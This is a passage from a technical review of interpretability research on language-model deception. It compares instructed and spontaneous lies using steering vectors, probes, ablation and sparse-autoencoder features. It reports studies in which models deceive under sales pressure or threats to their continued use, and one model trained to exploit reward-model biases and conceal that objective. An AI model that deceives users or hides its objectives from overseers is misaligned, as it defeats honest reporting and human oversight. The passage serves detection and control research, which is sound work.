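| Order to fabricate, reduce fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 | 0.62 |
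| Order to omit, reduce omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 | 0.61 |
| Order to be honest, induce fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.28 |
| Order to be honest, induce omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 | 0.98 |

The transfer scores in the last column are calculated from Luikham's results, with the midpoint of the random range as the control. For example, the spontaneous direction's score for reducing instructed fabrication is (87.5 − 37.8) / (87.5 − 6.9) = 0.62. The unsteered score cancels out, so it doesn't matter that Luikham gives slightly different unsteered scores for the instructed prompts in two places. Without the control, the same comparison gives 55.0 / 85.9 = 0.64, so the random directions make little difference here.

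Each deception vector clearly affects the other kind of deception too, while the random vectors mostly have no effect. The random vectors were a mild control, however, because they disturbed the model's text prediction less. Perplexity on ordinary text (lower means better prediction) was 4.8 without steering, 5.1 to 5.3 with the random vectors, and 7.3 to 9.1 with deception vectors of the same length. The greater disturbance from the deception vectors could explain part of the difference in effect, though that explanation would also have to account for why adding and subtracting a vector have opposite effects on deception.

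### Fabrications that disappeared under steering

The score of 1.6 for reducing spontaneous fabrication is unreliable because there was little fabrication to reduce. The score could be anything from 1.3 to 5.6, depending on which end of the random range serves as the control. Luikham therefore looked only at scenarios where the unsteered model scored at least 50 for fabrication, and counted how many fell below 50 with steering.

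The instructed direction made these responses honest in 28 of 29 scenarios (97%), and the spontaneous direction did so in 25 (86%). Random directions did so 35% of the time on average, a rate that is high partly because Luikham selected the scenarios for their high scores. Subtracting the random rate gives a transfer score of (97 − 35) / (86 − 35), or about 1.2.

### How far to trust the scores

Luikham rated 120 spontaneous responses by hand to check the judge model. The judge's ratings of whether a response was deceptive matched Luikham's in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission. Agreement was about as high with moderate steering as with none, but fell to 73% at a strength of 1.5, where the text became less coherent. The judge also rated coherence too highly, giving responses with impaired coherence an average of about 50, compared with 24 by hand.

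Incoherence can distort the omission measure, because a garbled reply leaves out the facts and can count as an omission even though the model has not concealed anything. For example, when Luikham subtracted a spontaneous omission direction taken from response tokens, omission in the instructed condition rose from 79.9 to 95.2, while coherence fell to 48. Coherence was at least 82 in every steered cell of the table above.

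The judge also sometimes penalized responses for leaving out details the user didn't need. Luikham studied only one model, and the conditions could be better matched, since they use separate scenarios and only the instructed prompts define deception.

### Scores above 1

A transfer score of 1.97 means that the instructed direction induced about twice as much spontaneous fabrication as the spontaneous direction did. The score reflects the greater strength of the instructed direction and can't be read as the percentage of a mechanism that the two conditions share. The instructed direction was also stronger when the prompt ordered the model to be honest, raising fabrication to 78.3, compared with 22.4 for the spontaneous direction.

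If each effect were the vector's strength multiplied by how easily the prompts respond to it, a vector twice as strong as the other would have a transfer score of 2, and the weaker one would have a score of 0.5. The product of the two scores would be 1 whatever the vectors' strengths. The actual product is about 0.55 (1.97 × 0.28) for inducing fabrication, about 0.55 for reducing omission, and 0.71 for inducing omission. Each direction therefore has some advantage in its own condition that strength doesn't explain. These products are rough because the judge's scale stops at 100, which compresses large effects.

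Luikham suggests that instructed deception may be more explicit in the model's activations and so give a more powerful vector. Alternatively, the instructed direction may control obedience. Adding it might then work like ordering the model to deceive, and subtracting it like ordering the model to be honest. Either could change a spontaneous answer without affecting whatever normally causes spontaneous lies.

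To test this, the researcher could add "Answer questions honestly" to the spontaneous prompts and compare the effect with that of subtracting the vector. The spontaneous direction doesn't have this problem, since none of the prompts used to derive it instruct the model to lie. Its scores of 0.62 and 0.61 for reducing instructed lies are lower, but they are better evidence that the transfer involves more than obedience.

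### Directions from self-chosen deception

Glover's *Caught and Corrected* demonstrates transfer from uninstructed deception more strongly. Glover placed three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B in 48 scenarios involving sales pressure, the model's own failures, or threats to its continued use. None of the scenarios instructed the models to lie. Another model graded about 6,900 responses, and Glover subtracted the average activations on one class of responses from those on the other.

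To test the resulting vector, Glover added an explicit order to hide the problem. Without steering, the models answered honestly in 0 to 7% of cases. Steering with the best-performing vector for each model raised this to 77%, 89% and 99% in the Gemma models, from smallest to largest, and to 88% in Llama. With a written instruction to be honest, the rate was only 1 to 11%.

Glover did not test purely instructed deception, because the prompt still contained the pressure that had produced the spontaneous lies. The models may have hidden the problem because of both that pressure and the order to conceal it. A cleaner test would remove the sales pressure or the threat, keep the order to conceal, and apply the same vector. Scoring transfer would also require a vector built from instructed lies as a ceiling and random vectors as a control.

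Glover's sample answers show why a truck with no leak is a useful control. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model disclosed the defect but also wrote that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The grader scored this as 0% deceptive, though the answer overstates the problem. At a higher strength, the model kept repeating sentences about needing to cover something up.

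Herbster and colleagues tested the reverse transfer. They built an honesty vector for Llama 3.3 70B from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, using prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report it truthfully or to deflect. Their companion post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, reports that steering the impostors with this vector in the game Among Us, where impostors have to lie to win, raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. The vector also raised measured honesty from 46.2% to 79.4% in a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice.

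The method that produced the 95% win rate also damaged the model, so the impostor may have lost because it played badly rather than because it deceived less. On a test of general helpfulness, the steered model's answers beat the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. A gentler method leaves tokens unchanged if they are already on the honest side of a boundary and moves the rest in proportion to their distance from it. With that method, the model won about 42% of the helpfulness comparisons and the other players' win rate still rose to 80%, so this result is more convincing. Neither result was compared with the effect of a vector built from lies told in the game, which would serve as a ceiling. The results therefore show that an instructed vector can affect other kinds of deception, but not how completely it transfers.

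### A direction that was hard to steer with

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a deception direction that could be read but not used for steering. Nyoma took the average difference between role-played lies and honest answers in Qwen2.5 1.5B and added it while the model answered eight factual questions. The right answer disappeared from all eight outputs, but none gave a specific, plausible false answer. The text had instead become incoherent and fictional, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Subtracting the vector from lies never restored the truth.

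Several differences could explain why Glover succeeded and Nyoma didn't. Glover's models were larger, and Nyoma's direction may have captured role-play rather than deception, as the fictional answers suggest. But a direction from a bluffing game did no better, so role-play may not be the whole explanation. Eight questions is also a small sample. If steering worked 30% of the time, it would fail on all eight about 6% of the time.

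Nyoma contrasts these failures with an average AUROC of 0.933 for detecting lies across model families. But the probes behind that figure used each activation's similarity to those on 48 reference prompts, not the steering direction, so the comparison doesn't show that a single direction detects lies well but steers poorly. In GPT-2, steering did recover some correct answers from lies learned in training, raising the average from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20.

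### Why reading and steering favor different places

Luikham found a clearer gap between how well probes detect deception and how well directions steer it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on the spontaneous condition was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.530 and an AUROC of 0.604. Yet directions from that position steered best. Directions from response tokens, where the probes did very well, were generally less effective and disturbed the text more.

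Telling lies from honest answers requires the difference between them to be large compared with the ordinary variation between runs. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.604 means that the group averages are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The two groups' scores overlap heavily, but averaging many runs can still reveal the direction in which the groups differ. Steering can then move the model along that direction by much more than the usual difference between the groups.

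A steering direction also depends on when the activations are recorded. By the middle of a deceptive reply, the model has already written part of the lie, so the activations also reflect the words it used. A probe can easily detect those traces, but adding them to another run may not make the model decide to lie. A direction taken from the end of the prompt doesn't include them, because the model hasn't started its reply.

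The layers where information can be read also differ from those where steering works. Glover could read deception at 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but could restore honesty by steering at only 3 to 9 of them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable through the model's own output layer only around layers 28 to 32. In the early layers, a vector can change which task the network performs before it has computed any answer. By the late layers the answer is easy to read, but few layers remain in which a change of task could take effect.

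Conversely, a direction can detect a distinction well but fail to steer the model as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated invented from real things perfectly. But adding the average difference between the model's activations for the two made it refuse less often and invent more answers. The direction that did produce refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with one of the detection directions. For code formatting, by contrast, a single direction both detected and controlled the behavior.

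Galeone and colleagues conclude that such a cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. Two of their detection directions worked almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. A low cosine between a detector and a steering vector may therefore result more from how the researcher built them than from the network itself.

### Different directions with the same effect

Luikham's steering vectors came from the last prompt token. At that token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 35, just above the layers Luikham steered (19 to 32). If the cosines between the two directions were just as low in the steered layers, two nearly perpendicular directions controlled the same behavior.

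Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a model's behavior. Suppose a later part of the network adds two numbers, a and b, and the model conceals the leak if the sum is high enough. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the sum by 1. An instructed lie might normally raise a and a spontaneous lie b. Steering with either vector would then work in both conditions, even though the two kinds of lie normally raise the sum through different numbers. Nadaf cites an earlier finding of more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behavior.

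Wang and colleagues studied this problem for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress the behavior. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it.

To find the directions, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's in each pair, and stacked the differences in a matrix. They extracted directions in three ways: by grouping similar differences and averaging each group, by finding the axes along which the differences varied most around their average (PCA), and by decomposing the matrix without first subtracting the average (SVD).

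One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models. In Qwen, all three methods produced directions that worked about equally well, but in Llama, only the first and third did. The Qwen result is better evidence that different directions can give the same control, because with only one group, the first method returns the overall average difference, and the third often returns nearly the same vector when that average is large.

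Their other comparison, which resembles the problem of the two sellers, is between refusals learned in safety training and refusals ordered by the prompt. Models refuse even harmless requests if the prompt tells them to refuse everything. The directions that suppressed the trained refusals had little effect on these instructed ones. Even five directions built specifically for refusals in ordinary contexts failed to control them reliably. Removing those five directions didn't stop the refusals in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Instructed and uninstructed versions of a behavior can therefore look alike in the output and still respond differently to steering. But because none of these directions reliably controlled the instructed refusals, it's hard to tell whether the mechanisms are separate or the right directions just weren't found.

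### What steering across conditions can establish

Steering each kind of deception with the other's vector does not establish a shared mechanism, because both vectors may act on a common output stage. Suppose a network has two switches, M1 and M2, and lies if M1 + M2 is greater than 0.5. A researcher who has found only M1, the switch for instructed lies, uses it to intervene on the seller that lies spontaneously.

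| Spontaneous run | Intervention | M1 | M2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest |
| Honest | Add 1 to M1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Lie |
| Deceptive | None | 0 | 1 | 1 | Lie |
| Deceptive | Subtract 1 from M1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Honest |
| Deceptive | Ablate M1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Lie |

Steering both starts and stops spontaneous lies here, even though those lies never use M1. Subtracting M1 stops them because negative M1 cancels M2, as it can in a swap. Ablating M1 leaves the lies in place, which shows that they don't depend on it. Anyone who repeats Luikham's experiment should therefore also ablate the same directions and check that the steered activations stay within the range found in unsteered runs.

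Cross-condition steering is closer to a necessary test of the variable claim. If both conditions encode the decision along the same direction at the same place, a good estimate of that direction from either condition should steer both. This holds only if each vector works in its own condition, the text stays coherent, and nothing in the prompt overrides the steering. Nyoma's direction failed in its own condition, so we could learn nothing from its failure in another. A failed transfer also would not count against the component claim, because shared heads can write in different directions.

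Luikham's results meet these requirements fairly well and are consistent with the variable claim, but they also fit two separate decisions that converge later in the network. To look for where they converge, a researcher could add the instructed vector at layer 19 and record how the activations change at each later layer, then do the same with the spontaneous vector. If the two changes start out nearly perpendicular and become similar by layer 35, the layer where they become similar is a good place to look for a common stage. The researcher could then ablate the shared change at that layer while the model tells unsteered lies in both conditions. If this stops both kinds of lie without affecting honest answers or the harmless game with reversed answers, unsteered lies probably pass through that stage too.

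## Features shared between the two conditions

A steering vector for deception may combine several signals, such as an instruction in the prompt, a decision to conceal and the word "no". If researchers could separate these signals, they could check which ones the instructed and spontaneous sellers share. The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features.

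### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative, so the code is sparse. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. If d_j is the direction of feature j, then

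h = b_dec + Σ z_j d_j + ε

The last term, ε = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on codes that are not sparse. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, each dictionary had 16,384 features for GPT-2 activations of 768 numbers, with 64 active at a time.

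In the car seller example, an SAE might rewrite the activation just before a denial as 3 times an "oil leak" direction, plus 2 times a "negation" direction, plus an error. People, or more often language models, add these labels after training by reading the texts on which each feature fires (has an activation above zero).

### Ranking the features and testing them

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, rank features by a difference in firing rates. Adapted to deception, the score of feature j is

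Δ_j = share of deceptive responses on which j fires − share of honest responses on which j fires

The researcher calculates this score separately in each condition, keeps the K features with the highest scores, and counts how many appear on both lists. Two random lists of K features from a dictionary of F would share K²/F features on average, which is about 0.6 when K = 100 and F = 16,384.

This baseline is too low because most features never fire in a conversation about a truck. If only 500 features fire, two random lists of 100 would share 100²/500 = 20 on average. Shuffling the "deceptive" and "honest" labels within each condition many times and recounting the overlap gives a better baseline. The baselines suggested for cosines (an irrelevant property and a split of one condition's examples) are also useful here.

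The next step is to intervene. To ablate a set S of features found in one condition, the researcher subtracts their contributions in the other:

h' = h − Σ z_j d_j, summed over the features in S

This leaves the reconstruction error in place. If the researcher instead sets the features to zero and passes on only the decoder's output, the error is lost too, and that loss might be what stops the lie. To amplify features, the researcher adds their directions to h. The transfer score applies to both interventions.

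The intervention matters because a feature can be active in both conditions without being a cause in either. The features below are invented.

| Feature | Fires more on instructed lies | Fires more on spontaneous lies | Removing it reduces instructed lies | Removing it reduces spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to conceal the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A "no" already in the reply | Yes | Yes | No | No |
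| An order to deny the fault | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The list of faults | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The features for the decision to conceal and for the "no" already in the reply are active in both conditions, but only the first helps cause the lie. The ranking leaves out the feature for the list of faults because that feature fires just as often when the seller is honest. It still matters to both kinds of lie, like the general-purpose components found by ablation, but isn't specific to either.

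### Eleven kinds of refusal

The clearest worked example of this approach is about refusal rather than deception. Joad and colleagues asked whether models decline different kinds of request through different mechanisms. Their 11 categories of prompt included harmful requests, requests the model can't fulfill, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each category, they subtracted the average activation on benign prompts from the average on prompts the model refused. They studied three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

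In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between vague requests and mistaken refusals, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so noise doesn't explain the low values. Differences in topic might explain some of them.

But steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same result. As the steering strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests but also more benign ones. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of each. The results are similar partly because of a ceiling effect, since directions can't differ much once the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of benign requests, depending on the direction.

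The directions also affected how the models refused. Gemma cited its limits as an AI in all of its refusals under the direction from prompts that treat the model as human, and treated the request as unclear in 76% of its refusals under the direction from vague requests. This pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B.

Ablation revealed larger differences between the categories. Removing a direction derived from safety refusals almost eliminated Gemma's refusals of most kinds of harmful request. In the non-safety categories, the refusal rate was still roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though it was lower for vague requests in the other two models. Non-safety refusals therefore depend partly on something outside the safety direction. But Gemma had refused all of these test prompts before the ablation, so removing the direction also stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals. This suggests that the two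 kinds of refusal have something in common.

Joad and colleagues looked for this common part with SAEs. They ranked features at the token just before the model's reply and averaged the directions of the top ten in each category. Adding the result to the activations produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign requests, while random features had much weaker effects. They also rebuilt the original refusal directions from refusal features alone, and the rebuilt directions had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

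They conclude that the categories share core features that control whether the model refuses, and that each category adds features that shape the wording. This would explain how directions with cosines near 0.5 can control the same behavior. Luikham found similar cosines between instructed and spontaneous deception, and steering worked in both conditions, though not equally well. Shared core features plus features specific to each condition are therefore a plausible explanation for deception too.

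The size of the refusal core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues took the top 1,000 of 16,384 features in each category and reported that 878 to 893 of them, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. Those counts can't be right, because any two lists must share every feature that appears on all 11, and at each layer some pair of lists shares only 731 to 787 features.

Even 731 is far more than the 61 expected for random lists. But ten of the categories used the same pool of benign prompts, which makes their lists more similar. The lists of 1,000 may also be too long for a meaningful ranking at a single token position. If fewer than 1,000 features had positive scores, the same inactive features could have filled the remaining places on every list. The steering results are better evidence for a core than these counts are.

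### Labeled features during strategic lies

The main studies of deception features each cover only one kind of deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers spontaneous lies in a game with hidden roles. The model secretly leads one team, and the other players ask which team it is on. The model will probably lose if it answers honestly. The game has a law against lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models lied at least once, although some were tested in very few trials.

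The researchers checked whether features with deception labels fired during these lies. In a Gemma model, the features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire during most of them, and only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features down or up, but the model kept lying about its team. Turning down features related to bananas with the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

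Despite these failures, the lies may have an internal cause that an SAE could find. The feature labels may be wrong, or several features may each be enough to produce the lie, so that adjusting one at a time has no effect.

In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts about insider trading and ignored the labels. The overall pattern of feature activations separated responses in which the model made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, trade execution and quantities. A model can also make an illegal trade without deceiving anyone about it, so these features may have nothing to do with deception.

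### Features of instructed concealment and instructed lies

Lim, Leow and Chia had much more success with instructed concealment in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026). They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They gave Qwen3 4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. Suppressing ten features made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it. Suppressing only the two labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" was just as effective, while other pairs from the ten worked 45.8% of the time on average.

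Lim and colleagues selected the features partly for their ability to change the model's answers on a set of 100 prompts, then tested them on the same prompts, so the effect might be smaller on new ones. They also started their search from words such as "hidden" and "private" in the prompt. Suppressing the features may therefore just have made the model ignore the instruction. Amplifying the ten features turned only 21% of honest answers into concealment.

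Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied instructed lies in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. Using honest, deceptive and neutral prompts, they asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements were true, then compared the models' features layer by layer. In Llama, the sets of active features under the honest and neutral prompts had a Jaccard index above 0.80 at every layer. The overlap between the honest and deceptive prompts fell sharply between layers 10 and 16. A few features fired almost exclusively under one of these two prompts.

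Long and colleagues did not intervene on these features, so nobody knows whether the lies depend on them. The deceptive prompt also contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", and a feature that responded to those words would look like a deception switch. One control would be an honest prompt with the same words, such as "never be dishonest or deceptive".

### Concealment acquired in training

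In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. In an earlier forum post, Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts. In each pair, one response concealed this objective and the other confessed it. After correcting for the number of tests, Hoffend found that 43 of 65,536 features differed significantly between the concealing and confessing responses.

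Hoffend then ran the same responses through the original Llama, which had no such hidden objective. One feature's average activation was 0.0168 higher on concealing responses in the trained model but almost the same in the original, so this feature's response seems to come from the training. Another feature fires on praise such as "That's an excellent question". Its average activation differed by 0.0398 in the trained model and 0.0200 in the original, so about half of that signal seems to come from the wording of the responses.

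The follow-up compared three stages of training. The first used documents that described the biases, the second trained the model to exploit them, and the third trained it to resist questions about its objective. The feature with almost no difference in the original model had differences of 0.0493, 0.0045 and 0.0168 across the three stages. The praise feature had no positive difference until the third stage. Hoffend infers that learned ways of deflecting questions replaced an early, crude signal for hiding.

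That account doesn't fit easily with the original model, where the praise feature already responded to concealing texts. The feature would have had to lose this response early in training and regain it later. Hoffend also averaged the activations over each response before encoding them, although SAEs normally encode one token at a time. Hoffend did not test whether any of the features caused concealment. Still, the features associated with concealment can apparently change during training, so a comparison between the two sellers should use the same version of the model.

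### Unreliable labels

A feature's label depends on the examples given to the labeler. When Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same features on different sets of prompts, one feature got the label "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on requests that the model couldn't fulfill. Two features with the same deception label may therefore do different things, and a feature that helps cause deception may have a label that doesn't mention it.

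Labels can still help when researchers combine many features. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It caught most lies while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest answers. But the weight of each feature was learned in training, and the same number of features with unrelated labels might have done about as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), sparse autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when classifiers could use five features.

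### Features that respond to words

The list for each condition may also consist mostly of features that respond to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning. They selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then took a few of the words that each feature responds to most strongly and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This alone raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

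The researchers had a language model look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it found text without reasoning that activated the feature, or paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it. None of the features met the researchers' strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature, but the researchers don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

Ma and colleagues think sparsity makes SAEs more likely to learn features for common words than for the behavior itself. Suppose a behavior adds 1 to the activation along the direction of a common word, and 0.2 along each of 25 other directions that reflect the behavior itself. Both parts have the same length, because √(25 × 0.2²) = 1. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.3 from every coefficient and sets any that would become negative to zero, the word's coefficient shrinks to 0.7 and the other 25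 disappear, so the SAE has a feature for the word but none for the behavior.

The same test is easy to run on the two sellers by adding harmless sentences containing "deny" and "conceal" to an honest seller's prompt. If a supposed deception feature fires on that prompt, it probably detects those words rather than deception. Features that detect words could make the measured overlap too low, because only the instructed prompt contains an order to deny, or too high, because both sellers talk about trucks, leaks and prices.

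### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

Gerasimov and colleagues got a higher figure with a smaller model and dictionary. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate was about 75%. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and those that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Those that rarely reappeared more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

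As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every SAE. Each SAE seems to divide that subspace into features differently. A researcher who compares the two sellers with one SAE at least uses the same features for both. But whether the two kinds of lie share a feature could depend on the SAE, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several SAEs and report how much the overlap varies.

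### Features that split or absorb one another

A larger dictionary may split a general feature into several specific ones. A "conceal a fault" feature could become one feature for concealing by denial and another for concealing by omission, and the overlap between the sellers' features would then depend on the size of the dictionary.

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires in its place. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for Asia that doesn't fire on India, because India has its own feature.

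Suppose every lie adds a vector c ("conceal") to the activations, and an order to lie also adds a perpendicular vector o of the same length. A spontaneous lie then adds c, and an instructed lie adds c + o. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both vectors perfectly.

| Dictionary | Active in the spontaneous lie | Active in the instructed lie | Features on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
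| Separate features for c and o | "Conceal" | "Conceal" and "order" | 1 |
| Features for c and for c + o | "Conceal" | "Conceal on orders" | 0 |

Training favors the dictionary with absorption because that dictionary represents the instructed lie with one active feature instead of two. The researcher would then find no overlap between the features active in the two conditions, even though both lies contain c.

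Researchers often measure absorption with a simpler task, identifying a word's first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that they find the features that best detect a letter, then count the words on which those features fail even though the letter can still be read from a direction in the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rates for deception features could be quite different.

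Researchers can detect absorption by comparing the features' directions as well as their identities. In the example, "conceal" and "conceal on orders" have a cosine of 0.71. But Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. They also define a causal similarity, which compares how the output changes when each feature is removed on the same input. This measure is zero for features that never fire together, such as "conceal" and "conceal on orders". To test whether such features serve the same function, the researcher has to add each to the other seller's activations.

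### Behavior in the reconstruction error

The features may not capture the cause of a lie. Suvorikova and colleagues trained small SAEs that left about 14% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a signal that accounts for much less than that could determine whether a seller conceals a leak.

The nearest measurement for deception comes from Moustafa and colleagues, who trained lie classifiers on Gemma 2 27B. At the one layer they compared, classifiers using SAE features performed about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly worse, on most datasets. The SAE encoding therefore kept most of the information the classifiers could use, but the model may rely on other information to lie.

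A researcher can measure how much of each seller's deception direction the features capture, because the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations splits exactly into two parts:

v = Σ (difference in average z_j) d_j + difference in average ε

If most of v is in the second part for the spontaneous seller, comparing features will reveal little about spontaneous lies. A behavioral check is to replace the activations with their SAE reconstructions while the model runs. If the seller stops concealing the leak but otherwise talks normally, the SAE has lost something the lie depends on.

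### What feature overlap can establish

Feature overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that two sellers share a variable. The SAE may have split a shared variable across several features, absorbed it into other features or left it in the reconstruction error. Features that do overlap may detect words or represent a lie that something else produced. Overlap is even less informative about whether the sellers share components, because many attention heads and MLP blocks can contribute to a single residual-stream feature.

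Intervening on features provides much the same kind of evidence as ablating or steering directions. If removing the features found in instructed lies also stops spontaneous lies, the spontaneous lies depend on something those features carry. The evidence is stronger if the features don't respond to inserted words and if removing other, equally active features doesn't stop the lies. It is also stronger if the model can still answer honestly and play the harmless game with reversed answers after the removal, and if other SAEs give the same result. As with other ablations, failing to stop spontaneous lies means little unless the removal reliably stops instructed ones.

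Researchers can also use an SAE to swap a single feature between the two sellers. If both "yes" and "no" answers change as the one-switch model predicts, the feature is a good candidate for the shared variable.

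## How to read partial overlap

Many comparisons will probably give results between fully shared and fully separate mechanisms. If the parts of the network identified from instructed lies account for half of the spontaneous ones, several internal arrangements could explain the result. A single score can't distinguish them, but several tests together can rule some out.

### Six structures

In each of the following structures, the two car sellers have something in common and something of their own.

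- **Separate triggers, common decision.** The order and the sales goal act through different parts, but both switch on the same "conceal the leak" signal. From there on, the two runs are alike.
- **Separate decisions, common output stage.** The order switches on one decision and the sales goal another. Later layers respond to either one by turning the true answer into a false one.
- **Shared core with additions.** Both lies depend on a common signal, but each also depends on a signal of its own, such as obedience in the instructed seller. The proposed core of refusal features, with extra features for each kind of refusal, has this form.
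- **Containment.** One kind of lie uses everything the other uses, and more besides.
- **Redundant routes in different proportions.** Two routes can each carry the decision, and both sellers have both routes. Instructed lies mostly use one and spontaneous lies mostly use the other.
- **General-purpose parts only.** The sellers share the parts that read the list of faults and write sentences, which an honest seller needs too.

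The distinction between the first two is slight. If later layers add the two decisions together and store the sum before using it, the sum is a common decision, and the two earlier decisions could equally be called triggers. Reporting the layer where the two runs converge is more useful than arguing about which name applies.

### What each structure predicts

Suppose the chance of a lie rises in proportion to a total signal. Let c be the part that both kinds of lie use, a the part that only instructed lies use, and b the part that only spontaneous lies use. The total signal is then c + a for an instructed lie and c + b for a spontaneous lie.

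Removing everything found in instructed lies takes away c and a. The spontaneous seller never used a, so it loses only c, whereas removing its own parts would cost it c + b. The transfer scores are therefore

T(instructed to spontaneous) = c / (c + b)

T(spontaneous to instructed) = c / (c + a)

Each score is the share of the receiving seller's signal that the other seller also uses. With c = 6, a = 7 and b = 4, the scores are 0.60 and 0.46. If b is 0, the instructed mechanism contains the spontaneous one, so the first score rises to 1 while the second stays at 0.46. The same formulas apply to swapping an honest state into a lie, because a subspace learned from instructed lies covers c and a but not b.

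Steering doesn't follow them, because it can make the model lie through a signal its lies don't normally use. The steering scores can therefore be close to 1 even when c is 0.

Redundant routes break the formulas too, since removing both does more than the two separate removals would suggest.

The table applies only if each intervention works in its own condition and the doses are comparable. The second column covers only the swaps that can distinguish one switch from two.

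| Structure | Swapping the decision | Ablating the other seller's parts | Steering with the other seller's direction | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate triggers, common decision | Near 1 both ways once the decision has formed, near 0 before | Removing the decision stops both kinds of lie; removing a trigger stops one | Works both ways | Same decision feature, different trigger features |
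| Separate decisions, common output stage | Near 0 both ways until the answer forms | Removing a decision stops one kind of lie; removing the output stage stops both | Works both ways | Only late features in common |
| Shared core with additions | Intermediate both ways | Intermediate both ways | Works both ways | Some on both lists, some on only one |
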